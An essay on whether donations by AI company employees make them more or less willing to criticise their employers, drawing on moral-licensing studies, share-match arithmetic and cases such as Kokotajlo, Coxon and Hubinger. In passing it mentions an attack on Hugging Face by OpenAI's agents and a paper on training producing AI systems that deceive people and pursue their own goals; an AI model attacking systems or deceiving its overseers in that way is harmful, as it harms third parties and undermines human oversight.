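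A pooled fund can separate donors from the groups they support. Hannah could give to a fund whose managers choose the recipients and don't tell her about grants in advance, so she couldn't punish a group for a critical report by withdrawing her share. AI companies could pay for evaluations the same way, by each contributing to a common fund that outsiders run. But the managers would then hold the power donors had given up, and a group they disliked might have no other source of funding. METR might also have to relax its ban on company money before it could take grants from the companies' fund.

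Grants that last several years give a group time to publish bad news before it has to ask for more money. If the testing group received $18 million in advance for three years, it could offend its donors in the first year and still pay everyone until the end of the third. The donors would bear the risk that the group did poor work, because they couldn't easily stop paying. The pressure to please donors would return as the grant ran out. The group could reduce it by having its grants end in different years, so that it never had to renew them all at once.

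A recipient that sells donated shares on receipt no longer gains when the company does well. Donor-advised funds usually do this with listed shares. Selling immediately can mean missing large gains if the price keeps rising, as it did after FTX's estate sold its Anthropic shares. A foundation with a large holding might also push down the price if it sold everything at once.

A group that has been given Anthropic shares could instead sell a fixed number each month and publish the schedule in advance. This would also protect it from suspicion that it sold early because a grantee working inside Anthropic had warned it of bad news. But a group that expects more gifts from Anthropic employees would still have a reason to care about the share price, because the employees still hold the shares that will fund those gifts.

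## Whether giving money makes insiders more or less likely to speak out

No published research measures whether donating changes how often AI company staff speak out. The evidence comes from a few well-reported episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic, the terms of employees' shares, and experiments on students and online volunteers who had little at stake.

### Giving instead of speaking

Hannah, the invented Anthropic engineer, has good reason to think she would achieve more by donating than by speaking out. If the company fires her, she forfeits 17,000 unvested options. Suppose she has pledged half of them on the older 3-to-1 terms, and Anthropic matches that half as each batch vests. If she keeps her job, she can give 8,500 shares and the company will add 25,500. At the offer price, those 34,000 shares are worth $2.8 million, enough to pay five full-time critics $140,000 a year for four years.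 An open letter from Hannah might get a day's coverage, while the critics could study every safety report Anthropic publishes and brief legislators on it.

Paid critics can also do work that she can't. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* lists four kinds of people who hold the companies to account: employees who object loudly or quit publicly, investigative journalists, experts who explain what a company is doing wrong, and advocates who publicise it. Donors can fund the last three.

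A well-funded group will probably also argue better than Hannah that AI companies are moving too fast, but it can't report a skipped safety test unless someone inside reveals it. Wiblin's own criticism of Anthropic depended on somebody leaking the text of a draft federal bill. He objected that under the bill, which he said the company had been quietly circulating, a government order to stop training a model would expire after 45 days.

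Insiders can make private facts public without speaking out under their own names. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found sixteen cases in about a year in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Donors who fund reporting on AI may therefore help make more such facts public. But journalists still need employees to supply those facts, and would have none to report if every worried engineer gave money and left the disclosures to colleagues. Readers also find it harder to judge an anonymous source's expertise and motives.

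Even general criticism can carry more weight when it comes from an insider. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Although the warning was familiar, staff at several companies responded by meeting to organise, and six people told reporters that employees were pressing executives for a pause. Coxon's departure was not the only cause, since the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had already alarmed many of them. But a donation to an outside group probably would not have had the same effect on his colleagues.

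Giving money instead of speaking out therefore makes the most sense for an employee who has no unusual knowledge and whose views others already express, and the least sense for one who has seen a fault the company is hiding. Many employees will fall between the two because they can't tell whether a colleague would disclose the same fault.

### Giving that makes speaking easier

Before she speaks out, an employee may want to know what her confidentiality agreement forbids, who will listen and how she will earn a living afterwards. Donors can fund help with all of this. AIWI directs insiders to organisations that offer free legal advice, explain how to make a disclosure safely and can help with legal and related costs. If Hannah's gift pays for a lawyer and a colleague then speaks out, the gift has worked, but counting only the donors who speak out would miss this.

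The help covers only part of the cost. If a fund paid $100,000 of Hannah's legal bills and a year's salary of $200,000, that would replace a little over a fifth of the $1.4 million in options she stood to lose. She might not need the salary, since she has about $2.2 million in vested options. A recent recruit with few vested shares would need it more.

A lawyer also can't give an insider rights that the law doesn't. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that many of the risks that worry AI employees aren't illegal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI includes some whistleblower protections, according to AIWI. Publicity can sometimes help too. In 2024 a departing OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing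 to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down in the face of media coverage.

Finding work afterwards is less certain. Of six named whistleblowers whose careers AIWI followed, three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability. One won legal vindication but can't find a job. Six people are too few to show what usually happens. New organisations need donors, so insiders could support people who have spoken out by funding the organisations they start. Support can also disappear. Civic Tech Field Guide's page *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* lists the fund of that name, which offered grants for legal expenses, as inactive in April 2026.

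In one recent case, employees' money worked roughly this way. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of breaking its policies and sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that several OpenAI employees had funded, publicly took the researchers' side. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers.

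So OpenAI employees had helped pay for a group that defended their colleagues. But the group defended them after they had lost their jobs, and there is no sign that the prospect of its support influenced what they did. The dismissals may frighten other employees more than the group's statement reassures them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article by someone who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning about letting the companies regulate themselves.

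### How a pledge might commit the donor

Giving could also make the donor more likely to speak out. If Hannah tells her colleagues that she is donating half her shares because AI is dangerous, she may find it awkward to say nothing when Anthropic releases a model she thinks is unsafe. Psychologists use the term "consistency" for this tendency to do more good after one good act.

The best experimental support comes from studies of the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone agrees to a small request and then receives a larger one. In one experiment, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood afterwards. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 37 results from such studies of helping and giving. People who had agreed to the first request did more good afterwards than people who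 had not, by 0.44 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ), which is a moderately large effect in psychology.

A group that Hannah funds could use the same technique by asking first for a donation and later for a public statement. But a technique that persuades students to sign up for an afternoon of giving blood may not persuade an engineer like Hannah to speak out when doing so could cost her $1.4 million.

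How the donor thinks about her gift may matter too. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of the research, concludes that people tend to keep doing good when they connect a good act with their values, and are more likely to ease off when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. On this account, Hannah would be more likely to speak out if she thought "I give because I want AI to be safe" than if she thought "I've already given 4,000 shares." *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which people wore a badge or wrote a slogan in support of blood donation. The small act generally led to more support for the cause when the researchers had prompted people to think about helping others.

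Experiments have given mixed results on whether it helps to make the first act public. In one, researchers gave some people a poppy to display, others a poppy hidden in an envelope and others nothing, then asked them all for a donation. Civil Society's *Slacktivism report claims that social media campaigns may be in vain* gives the average donations as $0.34 with a visible poppy, $0.86 with a hidden one and $0.15 with none. Good Authority's *Does slacktivism work?* reports that the same researchers found this advantage for private support across several field and laboratory experiments. The public act may have encouraged giving less than the private one did, but people who displayed a poppy still gave no less, on average, than people without one.

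Another experiment suggested the opposite. Researchers had 178 students share a video about a social cause, either on their own Facebook page or anonymously on someone else's. Those who shared it under their own names said they were more willing to volunteer, according to the World Economic Forum's *Slacktivism doesn't mean you're not engaging in real world efforts* (2017). The poppy experiment is somewhat better evidence because it measured money given rather than what people said they would do, but we can't infer much from either about a pledge worth millions.

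### Why donors may speak out more often anyway

Surveys can show whether people who donate also do more for a cause in other ways. Popular Science's *Just Liking A Cause Doesn’t Help* mentions a Georgetown University survey that linked supporting causes on social media with donating and volunteering more. But such a link can appear even when none of these activities affects the others.

In an imaginary company with 1,000 employees, 200 are very worried about AI. They are more likely than their colleagues to donate and to speak out, but donating doesn't affect whether anyone speaks out.

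| Employees | Number | Speak out |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried, donate | 100 | 10 |
| Very worried, don't donate | 100 | 10 |
| Less worried, donate | 100 | 1 |
| Less worried, don't donate | 700 | 7 |

Of the 200 donors, 11 (5.5%) speak out, compared with 17 (2.1%) of the 800 other employees. Donors are more than twice as likely to speak out, even though donating has no effect on whether they do. If donating did silence people, so that only 5 of the 100 very worried donors spoke out instead of 10, donors would still speak out more often than other employees, at 3% against 2.1%. A survey of this company would then suggest that donating encourages people to speak out when it actually discourages them.

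Anthropic's cut to its donation match allows a fairer comparison. Unless candidates knew about the cut in advance, people who received offer letters just before 17 May 2024 were probably about as worried about AI as those who received them just after. If the earlier group, which got the better match, gave more and spoke out less, that would suggest that generous matching discourages criticism.

But the comparison would probably involve too few people to answer the question. With 50 recruits on each side of the date and a 2% chance that each recruit speaks out, researchers would expect one critic in each group. They might learn more from private interviews, for instance by asking donors whether they had ever considered speaking out and what stopped them.

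### Whether a good deed makes silence feel acceptable

Moral licensing is the idea that after a good deed people feel free to behave less well. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways it could work. A good deed might act like a bank deposit that a person later draws on to do something wrong, or it might serve as a credential that makes later conduct look innocent. Hannah could feel that her gift makes up for her silence, or that nobody who gives so much to AI safety could be covering up for Anthropic.

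The idea became popular after experiments published in 2001 in which people who had shown they weren't prejudiced then expressed more prejudiced preferences. Hundreds of papers followed. In 2015, the first meta-analysis combined 91 studies and put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, the typical person who had just done a good deed would behave worse than about 62% of people who had not.

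But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates the average. One correction compares small studies with large ones. Suppose experiments with a margin of error of 0.3 find an average effect of 0.50, and larger experiments with a margin of 0.1 find 0.15. The effect falls by 0.35 as the margin falls by 0.2. Continuing the same line to a perfect study, with no margin of error, gives:

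0.15 − 0.1 × (0.35 / 0.2) = −0.025

With these invented figures, the true effect would be about zero. When researchers applied this kind of method to the early meta-analyses, the licensing effect fell to −0.05. A different correction, which estimates how many unsuccessful studies went unpublished, gave an effect of 0.18, according to *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a newer meta-analysis.

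Two recent meta-analyses look at when licensing happens. Ferguson and colleagues separate experiments in which people could do something bad, such as cheat, from those in which they could do something good, such as donate. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* compares people who knew others could see their choices with people who were alone or online. Positive figures in the table mean people behaved worse after a good deed.

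| Situation | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to do something bad | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Chance to do something good, outside foot-in-the-door studies | 0.03 | Not needed, already near zero |
| Others can see the choice | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Nobody can see the choice | 0.13 | About zero |

Speaking out is a good act that an employee can choose to do, so the 0.03 in the second row is probably the closest match. It doesn't support the idea that donors go quiet because they feel they have done enough. The first row would be more relevant if hiding a known danger counts as a bad act, but that effect also disappears after correction.

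The third row gives more reason for concern. If licensing depends on having an audience, an employee who gives quietly through a donor-advised fund should be unaffected, while one who is well known for her generosity might feel freer to stay silent. Anthropic's founders, who have publicly announced their pledge, fit the second description best. However, the figure comes from only 11 results with 546 participants, and the corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 0.79. The observers were also usually strangers, whereas Hannah's colleagues would know both that she had given money and that she had said nothing about a skipped test, and they might judge her more harshly as a result.

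Attempts to repeat the original experiments have mostly failed. Xiao and colleagues reran one of the 2001 studies with 932 American participants. Each participant first chose among five job applicants, the best of whom was a white man, a Black man or a white woman. They then said whether a different job suited one race or one sex better. In the original study, people who had been able to pick the Black man or the woman later favored white people or men more strongly for the second job. In the rerun, the effect was close to zero for race and reversed for sex.

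Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) drew studies at random from the published research and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large, presenting the results in *Moral Licensing*. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. Only two did so in the replications, one of them borderline. Five showed consistency instead, three of them in experiments about charitable giving, and the other 18 showed no clear effect.

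These replications took place online, where participants had little sense of being watched, so they can't rule out licensing among people who give in front of their colleagues. For ordinary private donors, though, the evidence is now against it. None of these experiments involved AI company staff or a decision that could end a career, and the fear of losing a job may matter much more than a feeling of having done enough.

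### How matched shares tie a cause to the share price

Giving could also discourage criticism if the charity's money is still in the company's shares, because criticism that lowers the share price would also reduce what the charity has to spend.

If an employee with 1,000 vested shares on Anthropic's older terms donates 500, the company adds 1,500 and she keeps 500. If the share price then falls by $1, she loses $500 and the charities lose $2,000. The table compares this with other arrangements.

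| Arrangement | Her loss if the price falls $1 | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps all 1,000 shares | $1,000 | $0 |
| She gives 500, with no match | $500 | $500 |
| She gives 250 with a 1-to-1 match | $750 | $500 |
| She gives 500 with a 3-to-1 match | $500 | $2,000 |
| The same, after the fund has sold the shares | $500 | $0 |

Whether the gift makes her more protective of the share price depends on how much she cares about the charities. Let w be the value she places on a dollar for charity, compared with a dollar for herself. If she had kept everything, a $1 fall would feel like losing $1,000. After a gift with a 3-to-1 match, it feels like losing:

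$500 + $2,000w

This is more than $1,000 when w is above 0.25. In general, if each share she gives is matched with m more, the gift increases her concern about the price when w is greater than 1/(1 + m). The threshold is 0.5 for a 1-to-1 match and 1 with no match.

Most willing donors probably pass this test. An employee who gives up $1 so that charity receives $4 presumably values that $4 at least as much as her own dollar, which puts w at 0.25 or higher. Someone with a lower w could still give for a tax deduction or to impress colleagues. But people who give for the sake of the cause will usually have more reason to protect the share price than if they planned to keep all their shares. This effect begins when they decide to give, because the value of the planned donation already depends on the price.

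Once the fund sells the employee's donated shares, the charities hold cash, and a fall in Anthropic's share price no longer reduces the value of her gift. She then has only 500 shares to worry about instead of 1,000, so giving has left her freer to criticise Anthropic. Until the sale, the irrevocable transfer to a donor-advised fund prevents Anthropic from taking the shares back if it fires her, but their value still moves with the market. The match can also arrive later than the gift. It took about two months for the donations that employees made in August 2026, so a fund could sell the employee's 500 shares at once and still be waiting for 1,500 more.

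Losing her job would reduce what Hannah can give to charity far more than a small fall in the share price. She has 44,000 options left, and if she gives half of them with the 3-to-1 match, charities will receive 88,000 shares. If she were dismissed, they would lose the 34,000 that depend on her unvested options. A 39% fall in the share price would cost them as much. If leaving also ended the match on vested shares she hadn't yet donated, the charities would lose 74,500 of the 88,000, or 85%. She could reduce that risk by donating her vested shares and waiting for the match to arrive before she spoke publicly. But the lock-up prevents her from giving most of them until spring 2027, and she may need to warn people about a dangerous model before then.

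One critic is also unlikely to move the share price. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares, so a $1 fall would cut the company's value by $13.2 billion. Investors already know that some researchers think AI is dangerous, and another engineer saying so gives them little new information. The price swings in Anthropic's first week of trading would have hidden the effect of most open letters.

A private fact could matter more. If Hannah revealed that Anthropic had concealed a failed safety test, customers might leave and regulators might delay its next model. If there were a 1% chance that her disclosure would lower the price by 10%, or $8.30, the expected fall would be 8.3 cents a share. For the employee who gave 500 shares with a match, the expected loss would be about $42 for herself and $166 for her charities. Neither sum would deter many people who were willing to risk their jobs.

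But she may care about everyone's donations, not just her own. The founders' and employees' pledges and the match total about 2.14 billion shares. On the same assumptions, her disclosure would reduce the expected value of those donations by about $178 million. An employee who had given nothing could make the same calculation, so this reason for silence doesn't depend on her own gift. A generous culture at the company could still discourage criticism if staff think everyone's donations depend on the share price.

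That calculation leaves out the good the disclosure might do. Fixing a dangerous fault could be worth far more than the lost donations, only some of which would have gone to AI safety. And if the fault is likely to become public eventually, keeping quiet only postpones the fall in the share price while more people use the model.

The share numbers and the terms of the match are real, but no study has shown that AI employees hold back criticism to protect their donations. If they do, the pressure to stay quiet will be greatest on people who know something serious enough to move the share price. Funds could remove much of that pressure by selling donated shares as soon as they receive them.

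## Insiders who gave, spoke out or did both

A few insiders have left enough of a public record to compare what they did with their money and what they said about their employers.

| Person | Shares | Gave or gave up | Said publicly | Order | Employed at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Nearly $2 million, vested | Risked all of them, then kept them | OpenAI could not be trusted to act responsibly | Risked the shares, then spoke | No |
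| Jacob Coxon, OpenAI and then Anthropic | OpenAI shares of undisclosed value | Pledged 10% of income, gave up unvested Anthropic shares | Both companies were gambling with people's lives | Resigned and spoke together; date of pledge unclear | No |
| Richard Ngo, OpenAI | Undisclosed | Reportedly gave away substantial sums | Events at OpenAI had made it harder to trust his work would do good | Dates of gifts unclear | He was leaving |
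| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Undisclosed | Pledged 10% of income | Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Date of pledge unclear | Yes |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About $20 billion | Pledged 10% of income, later 80% of his shares | Anthropic had made some mistakes | Pledged, then spoke | Yes, as chief executive |

Risking or forfeiting shares differs from donating them because no charity receives anything. Kokotajlo's case is therefore evidence about the financial cost of speaking out, while the other four also involve gifts or pledges.

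### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release that contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and barred them from revealing that promise.

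Kokotajlo refused, risking vested equity that he estimated made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox published the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about them, and within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he could not have known he would when he refused.

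The agreement also makes it harder to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI before then. A former employee who said nothing might have been content or might have signed a contract she couldn't mention.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns publicly when internal channels fail. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

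Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI might develop. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Press accounts of his case focus on the equity he was ready to lose, with little about gifts to charity. His case shows that a large shareholding doesn't always keep an insider quiet, but we can learn little from it about how donors behave.

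### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 and later moved to Anthropic. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He is one of the Anthropic insiders who signed the 10% pledge.

On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

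Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon said he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. By his account, the shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company's listing. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Critics dispute that Coxon spent four months at Anthropic. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) quotes a commentator who says he was there for less than two months. If so, he had seen less of the company and was further from receiving his first shares, but he gave up his unvested equity either way.

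He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He rejects the word "whistleblower", saying that he revealed no secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

### Why he kept his OpenAI shares

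Coxon still owns OpenAI shares. At a Stanford event in November 2026, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he had not given them up. "I like money, bro," Coxon replied, and he agreed that it was "blood money". He said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

Coxon's pledge covers only a tenth of his income, so keeping the shares doesn't break it. Unlike an employee who gives money instead of speaking, he spoke out because he thought it might change something, and kept the money because he doubted that giving it away would.

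Reich thought donating the shares would give Coxon more moral authority, and he may be right about how audiences would react. But the shares are also a reason to believe Coxon, because a slowdown in AI development would probably make them less valuable. Someone who wanted only to protect his OpenAI stake might have attacked Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he would hardly have accused OpenAI of the same recklessness.

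Coxon told the Stanford audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research. He did not rule out returning to an AI company. He has kept campaigning. On the day of Anthropic's listing, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself, Nolan reports.

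### Who helped to publicise the warning

Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* gives two examples of earlier resignations over similar fears. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Neither got anywhere near the more than 170 million views that Coxon did.

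Within 15 minutes of Coxon's post, three prominent advocates had shared it, according to Townhall: Kokotajlo, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. The fourteenth person to share it was Max Nadeau, who works on AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving.

The day after the post, a public relations firm called DEY. tried to book an interview for Coxon, according to an email obtained by the news site Pirate Wires. That same day a Fox News presenter asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and he answered, "Not at all." RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) presents the email as contradicting that answer. Coxon told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation before he posted, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to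 help spread the message.

The email dates from after the announcement, so it is consistent with what he told the Post, but it is much harder to reconcile with "Not at all". Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the investigation concerned the publicity and did not challenge his claims about AI.

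The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a broader criticism in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before working on a frontier model, and so his alarm did not come from what he saw at work. Goertzel's main evidence is a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon reportedly received in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Goertzel concedes that the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

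Coxon was interested in AI risk early on, and has said that he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school. But Hindustan Times' profile casts doubt on the idea that he joined the companies to change them from within. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", and a friend once tried and failed to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it might be dangerous. He says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

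If the critics are right about the network, donations made Coxon's speech more effective, because nonprofits that depend on donors were ready to spread his message and helped him reach people he could not have reached alone. None of these accounts traces the nonprofits' money to AI company employees, however, so the case only shows what insiders' gifts could do. The help also let his opponents discuss his backers instead of his argument.

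Kokotajlo's example suggests that one person speaking out can lead another to do the same. Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, and he has said the AI Futures Project inspires the work he wants to do next.

### Ngo's giving and writing

Ngo worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI for about three years before leaving in November 2024. In a public farewell message, he wrote that he still had unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, and that these made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run. Those twelve months began with the board's brief removal of Altman and included the dispute over exit agreements.

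He had also discussed the dangers of AI while he worked there. In 2022 he, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann published *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which explains how training could produce AI systems that deceive people and pursue goals of their own. He did not use the paper to criticise OpenAI's conduct. He now works independently and writes essays and fiction about AI.

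Ngo has reportedly given away a good part of the money he made, but the amounts, dates and recipients are poorly documented. If he gave before he left OpenAI, the gifts did not stop him from criticising it, but if he gave afterwards, leaving may have freed him both to give and to criticise.

### Critics who still have their jobs

The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research into making AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but Stanciuc reports that he also said the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether its current work would lead to one.

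The first part of his reply was fairly safe for an Anthropic employee, because the company itself warns investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks. It was bolder to tell the public, weeks before a record share sale, that the company had no plan for its most important safety problem. There is no public sign that Anthropic punished him, but he leads research the company needs, and a junior engineer couldn't count on the same tolerance.

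Amodei gave to charity long before he had a company. Infobae reports that he explained publicly how he had chosen to give $10,000 to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines. In October 2026 he replied at length to Calvin, who had listed nine Anthropic actions that he thought conflicted with its stated concern for safety. Amodei agreed that some were mistakes and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thought Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including one involving a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

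He defended the rest of the record, as one would expect from a chief executive. His admissions show that a major donor can criticise his own company, but he has no manager to fear and owns vested shares.

A current employee can both give and speak out without being senior. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI engineer who funded Guardrails Alliance, explained his reasons to WIRED under his own name.

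In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had warned colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to understand and control. The company suspected them of giving an outside researcher information about its designs. A week before the firings, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

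OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the researchers "for raising safety concerns or speaking out". They dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

Hubinger gave an opinion, whereas OpenAI accused the three researchers of sharing technical information. The companies differ in other ways, but both guard technical information closely. Anthropic told staff not to share model architectures with METR's researchers, even when it gave those researchers access similar to its own employees'. An insider may therefore be fairly free to say that AI could kill everyone, but risk her job if she describes the design that worries her.

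### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees can also speak out together. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE notes, a group of researchers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the risks of self-improving AI models. The signatories included employees of frontier AI companies, and two of those companies endorsed the letter.

Signing with many colleagues is much safer than speaking alone. Suppose Hannah, the invented Anthropic engineer, and 499 others sign a letter that the company dislikes, and it dismisses five of them at random. She has a 1% chance of losing her $1.4 million of unvested options:

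0.01 × $1,400,000 = $14,000

Her expected loss is $14,000, compared with $1.4 million if she wrote the letter alone and the company was certain to fire her for it. The risk is close to zero when her employer endorses the letter.

That makes a letter like this easier to sign and less informative about its signatories. A signatory may have been willing to risk her career, or she may have joined once she knew her managers approved. The anonymous signatures on the 2024 letter suggest how much this reassurance matters, because people working at OpenAI at the time didn't have it.

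A letter that employers endorse can still show lawmakers that concern extends beyond a few people who have resigned, and staff can later hold their employers to it. But because the signatories asked for something two companies already supported, their signatures are weak evidence that donors will speak out when their employer objects.

### What a handful of cases can't settle

These cases show that insiders can both give and speak out. Hubinger and Amodei did both while employed, and Coxon's pledge did not stop him from resigning publicly. The cases don't show how often donors speak out. If five Anthropic donors had done so, they would make up a tenth of the 50 known signatories of the 10% pledge but only 0.2% of the roughly 2,650 people in the company's matching programme.

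Working out whether giving affects speaking out would also require knowing how often people who don't give speak out. Saunders and Sharma may have spoken out without giving, but either could have donated privately. Employees who say nothing publicly leave no public record, whether they give quietly or not at all. Journalists write about people like Coxon because they are unusual.

A researcher could learn more by matching records of giving with the names on open letters. She would start with everyone who worked at a company on a given date, not just its known critics. She would then mark who had signed the 10% pledge or appeared in federal records of political donations, and check who later signed a letter. She would have to leave out donations made after the letter, since they couldn't have affected the decision to sign.

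A former OpenAI employee named Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter under his own name. An Anthropic researcher named Daniel Ziegler later funded Dream NYC, and the two are probably the same person. If so, he spoke out before he made those political gifts, so they can't explain why he signed.

She would also need to compare donors with colleagues who were about as worried about AI. Past safety research and attendance at effective altruism events would be rough guides to how worried someone was. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one such conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Neither measure would capture everything that makes someone both generous and outspoken.

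The Wall Street Journal has counted Anthropic pledgers, but nobody appears to have matched donors to the names on the letters.

Fifty people would be enough to detect only a large effect. If 10% of all staff signed a letter, the expected number of signatures from the 50 pledgers would be five, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to nine. With 500 donors, the expected number would be 50, and chance would usually produce between 37 and 63. If giving reduced the rate from 10% to 7%, about 35 of the 500 would sign and the difference would probably be noticeable, but it would be undetectable among the 50.

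Public records name too few donors for the larger test. Anthropic's matching programme has more than enough participants, but the company would have to let independent researchers use the list without managers learning who had given, signed or done both.
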